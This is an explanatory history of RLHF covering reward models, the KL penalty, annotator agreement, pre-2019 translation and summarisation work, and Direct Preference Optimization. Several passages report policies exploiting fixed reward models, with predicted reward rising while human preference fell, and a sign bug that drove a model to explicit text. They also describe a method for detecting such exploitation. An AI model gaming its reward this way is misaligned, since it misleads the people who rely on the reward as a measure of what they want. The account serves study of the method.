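In language-model training, the reward model scores a complete response instead of a single time step, so how people weigh the moments of a clip hardly matters. Adding a constant to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged, so Stiennon and colleagues set that constant by making the scores of human-written summaries average zero.

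Wilson and colleagues required both options in a comparison to start from the same state. The 2017 team dropped this rule, but language-model training satisfies it automatically, because two responses to the same prompt always start from the same state. A language model can also start again from any prompt as often as needed.

The learner no longer tracked its uncertainty about the reward, even with a small ensemble like the 2017 team's. Stiennon's team trained between three and ten versions of each reward model from different random starts, but used only the one that did best on held-out comparisons instead of combining them as an ensemble. The formulas that the OpenAI teams give for training their reward models also leave out the 2017 team's allowance for random answers.

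Training on rankings required a new technique because the pairs in a ranking overlap heavily. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs but has only 362,880 possible orders, so it can carry at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 separate comparisons could. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response appeared in up to eight pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also saved computing time.

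### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

The most important addition is a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the one it started from. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\rho(y \mid x)$ the probability under the starting model. Reinforcement learning then maximises

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

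A response that has become more likely than it was at the start loses some of its reward, and $\beta$ sets how much. Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In Stiennon's final 1.3-billion-parameter model, the divergence was 18 and $\beta$ was 0.05, so the average penalty was 0.9. To offset it, the model had to raise its average reward by 0.9. Under the choice model, people prefer a response with that much more reward than another about 71% of the time.

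Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from two papers by Natasha Jaques and co-workers. The first, from 2017, tuned sequence-generating models with rewards based on music theory, and the second trained a dialogue system. The work on comparing robot trajectories used no such penalty, partly because its policies usually had no initial behavior worth preserving. A language model already writes fluently, and further training can damage that fluency. When Ziegler's team removed the penalty in a test that rewarded positive text, the model produced strings of repeated words.

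The penalty also keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text that people have compared, which is the only kind the reward model scores reliably. This matters more when comparisons are collected in batches, because the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it. Ibarz and colleagues had seen agents exploit frozen reward models in Atari games, and Stiennon and colleagues saw the same with summaries. As they weakened the penalty, people at first liked the summaries better, then worse, and eventually the predicted reward rose while people's preference fell. The penalty therefore partly replaces the fresh comparisons that the 2017 method collected throughout training.

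It is unclear how much a designer needs the KL penalty. Anthropic's team set its coefficient to 0.001, and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty came to less than 0.1. They say it may have been unnecessary. Their weekly rounds of new comparisons may have partly served the same purpose, but they did not test this.

Bai and colleagues also found a way to detect exploitation of the reward model without collecting new human judgments. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained the policy against the first model and used the second only to score it. The two models' scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's score rose above the second's. The gap measures how far the policy is exploiting errors specific to the first model. This method would miss errors that both halves of the data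 share.

The KL penalty keeps the text fluent but doesn't affect the goal the model is trained toward. Ziegler's team learned this from a bug that reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The model stayed fluent, but overnight it learned to write only sexually explicit text, because annotators had been told to give such text very low marks.

### What the annotators rewarded

Using a larger pool of annotators made the labels less likely to match the researchers' own judgments. In robotics, the researchers often answered the questions themselves, so the labels reflected what they wanted. Ziegler and colleagues bought their labels from the company Scale AI. In the four-way choices, where guessing gives 25% agreement, two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time, but a researcher and an annotator agreed only 44% of the time on style and 38% on summaries of Reddit posts.

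The summariser learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred its Reddit summaries to those written by people in 96% of cases, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post to the model's summary. The researchers suspect that some annotators looked for copied text as a quick check of accuracy. Copying did help keep the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only statements that the source supported.

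Stiennon's team responded by supervising its annotators more closely. The team trained them on examples, explained disagreements, ran a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of pairs, the annotators then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this data produced summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of that advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries.

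Bai and colleagues at Anthropic took the opposite approach, letting annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and checking the quality of their writing instead of their choices. Researchers and annotators agreed only about 63% of the time, but the assistant still improved substantially.

### Translation and summarisation before 2019

Researchers in language processing had been working on the same problem separately. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, January 2016) described a translation system that learns without being shown correct translations. It proposes a translation, receives a score for it, and adjusts. The scores came from a program that compared each proposal with a human translation hidden from the system. Later that year, *Stochastic Structured Prediction under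 Bandit Feedback* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016) analysed a version that learns from comparisons between two outputs. These methods adjusted the system directly after each piece of feedback and had no reward model to retain it.

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) called translation a natural problem for "reinforcement learning from human feedback" in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, which appeared in July 2017, a month after Christiano and colleagues' preprint. The phrase was thus used in language processing several years before it became the method's name. Nguyen and colleagues simulated the feedback, adding errors modelled on those people make.

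*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) studied how reliably real people judge translations and how well a learned estimate of the reward can reproduce their judgments. People agreed with each other about equally on five-point ratings and on comparisons. In Christiano and colleagues' work with robots, comparisons were much more consistent, so their advantage may depend on the task.

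*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticizes the teams of Christiano, Ziegler and Stiennon for promoting comparisons without evaluating how reliable they are. This criticism is too harsh on the last two teams, which published detailed agreement rates. Ziegler's team had also tried ratings from 1 to 10 and dropped them because annotators' standards shifted as the model improved. But a proper test would collect ratings and comparisons of the same texts under the same conditions, as Kreutzer's team did for translation.

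The project closest to the robotics work came from Darmstadt, where Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), in *APRIL: Interactively Learning to Summarise*, built a system that summarises several documents for one particular reader. The system shares its name with Akrour and colleagues' 2012 method, which the paper does not cite. The reader compares pairs of candidate summaries, the system fits a weighted sum of word-pair features with the Bradley-Terry formula, and reinforcement learning then assembles a summary that ranks highly. The earlier translation methods could need hundreds of thousands of answers, but the team wanted to use very few, because readers differ on what is important.

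They therefore chose the questions actively, picking the summaries whose quality the system was least sure about. The table shows how well the learned ranking matched the simulated reader's true ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A general rule for judging summaries scored 0.206 without using any answers.

| Simulated reader | 10 random | 10 chosen | 100 random | 100 chosen |
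|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes mistakes | 0.211 | 0.253 | 0.258 | 0.418 |
| Answers at random 30% of the time | 0.210 | 0.229 | 0.212 | 0.330 |
| Often errs when summaries are close | 0.206 | 0.211 | 0.210 | 0.225 |

With a perfect reader, 100 chosen questions improved on the general rule about four times as much as 100 random ones. The gain almost disappeared with the third kind of reader, who most resembles a person struggling with close calls. The uncertainty rule ignores how hard a question is to answer, a weakness that information gain corrects. Seven people later compared summaries on three topics, and all preferred the new system's to those of an older method. However, both systems had learned from the error-free program's answers.

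The Darmstadt group had a connection to preference-based reinforcement learning. In its 2018 paper, the group thanked Johannes Fürnkranz, who had co-written *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* in 2011, and Christian Wirth, whose preference method for simulated robots it cited alongside the 2017 paper. The group also tried the reinforcement learning algorithm that Wirth had used, but an older one worked better for summaries. *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019), a longer account, adds a study of how reliably real readers compare summaries and reports that ten questions were enough to improve on summaries written without asking any.

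The same laboratory then moved from learning a reward for each reader to learning a single reward for everybody. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) learned this reward from existing human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. They converted the ratings into pairs, trained a network on them with the standard logistic formula, and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. The network predicted the ratings slightly better when trained on pairs than when trained on the ratings themselves. Five people then rated 30 summaries from each of three systems on a three-point scale. The new system averaged 2.52, and the other two averaged 2.27 and 1.66.

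Böhm's paper and Ziegler's both appeared in September 2019. Ziegler's team describes Böhm's work as concurrent and cites the interactive summariser in passing. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were following both 2019 papers. The German work on preference-based reinforcement learning is therefore linked to OpenAI through the Darmstadt summarisers, but the link is weak because Ziegler's team had already assembled the same steps from the 2017 paper before Böhm's came out.

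### Training without a reward model

Later work removed the reward model as well. For the reward with a penalty, Ziegler and colleagues had written down the best possible policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It makes each response more likely than before by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Ziegler's team used the formula to check how close their training came to the optimum. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and colleagues at Stanford read it in the other direction. If a policy is the best one for some reward, then that reward must be

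$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share this constant, so it cancels when a person compares them. Putting the expression into the choice model gives

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\rho(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\rho(B \mid x)}.$$

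The developer can now train the language model directly on the comparisons, as if it were the reward model. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of $A$ and halved that of $B$. Then $\Delta$ is $0.1 \times \log 4$, or about 0.14, and the predicted chance that a person prefers $A$ is 53%. If people did choose $A$, training pushes the two probabilities further apart. This replaces reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training. The drawback is that the comparisons usually come from a fixed collection, so nobody corrects the model's responses once they differ from those in the collection.

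One of the method's authors, Chelsea Finn, works mainly on robot learning, and robotics researchers soon extended the idea to behaviour with many steps. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2024) is by Joey Hejna, Rafailov, Finn and others, including Dorsa Sadigh, who led the 2017 driving paper, and Bradley Knox, who introduced TAMER. They start from Knox's regret model, in which people judge how far each action falls short of the best one. If the ideal policy also earns a small bonus for keeping its actions varied, this shortfall is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives the action. The learner can therefore score a clip by adding up those logarithms:

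$$P(A) = \frac{e^{S(A)}}{e^{S(A)} + e^{S(B)}}, \qquad S = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later steps and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1 and each clip has two steps. If the policy gives the actions in clip $A$ probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in clip $B$ 0.2 and 0.3, the products are 0.20 and 0.06, so the predicted chance of choosing $A$ is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.06), or 77%. With a single step, and with probabilities measured relative to a starting model, the formula becomes that of Direct Preference Optimization. Research on robots and vehicles had supplied a model of human choice that helped to generalise a method for language models, and Moletta and colleagues later used such methods to teach robot arms to fold clothes.

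### Would RLHF have come anyway?

Christiano took up this question in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which defended his earlier work against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He argued that RLHF had so far added little to companies' income, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He thought it would matter more as models improved, but that others would almost certainly have developed it by then. Critics replied that RLHF had helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for a mass audience, and that the excitement over ChatGPT had attracted a great deal of money sooner than would otherwise have happened.

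Some form of RLHF would very probably have appeared without OpenAI, and the history of language processing supports Christiano on this point. Böhm's team learned a reward from human judgments and used reinforcement learning to train a summariser against it, without citing the 2017 paper. They cited work on inverse reinforcement learning and translation instead. Kreutzer's team had taken similar steps for translation the year before, so by 2019 several groups were in a position to develop the general method.

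But these projects were small and tied to a single task. Böhm's team kept its pretrained text encoder fixed, because 2,500 summaries were too few to adjust it, and one of its two summarisers could only select sentences from the article. Applying the method to a large general model required money, annotators and a reason to try. The OpenAI teams' reason was partly safety. Stiennon and colleagues say they were motivated in part by long-term concerns about AI systems that don't do what people want, and chose summaries as a manageable first case. A company interested only in sales might have relied on imitation for longer.

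The InstructGPT results give some idea of what imitation alone would have achieved. Annotators ranked the original GPT-3 last. A carefully written prompt improved it considerably, training on sample answers improved it further, and reinforcement learning on comparisons gave the best results. People preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 with the good prompt 71% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues' results show that comparisons had a real benefit over imitation, which counts somewhat against Christiano's view that the two were nearly equal. The results don't show how soon another laboratory would have found the same thing.
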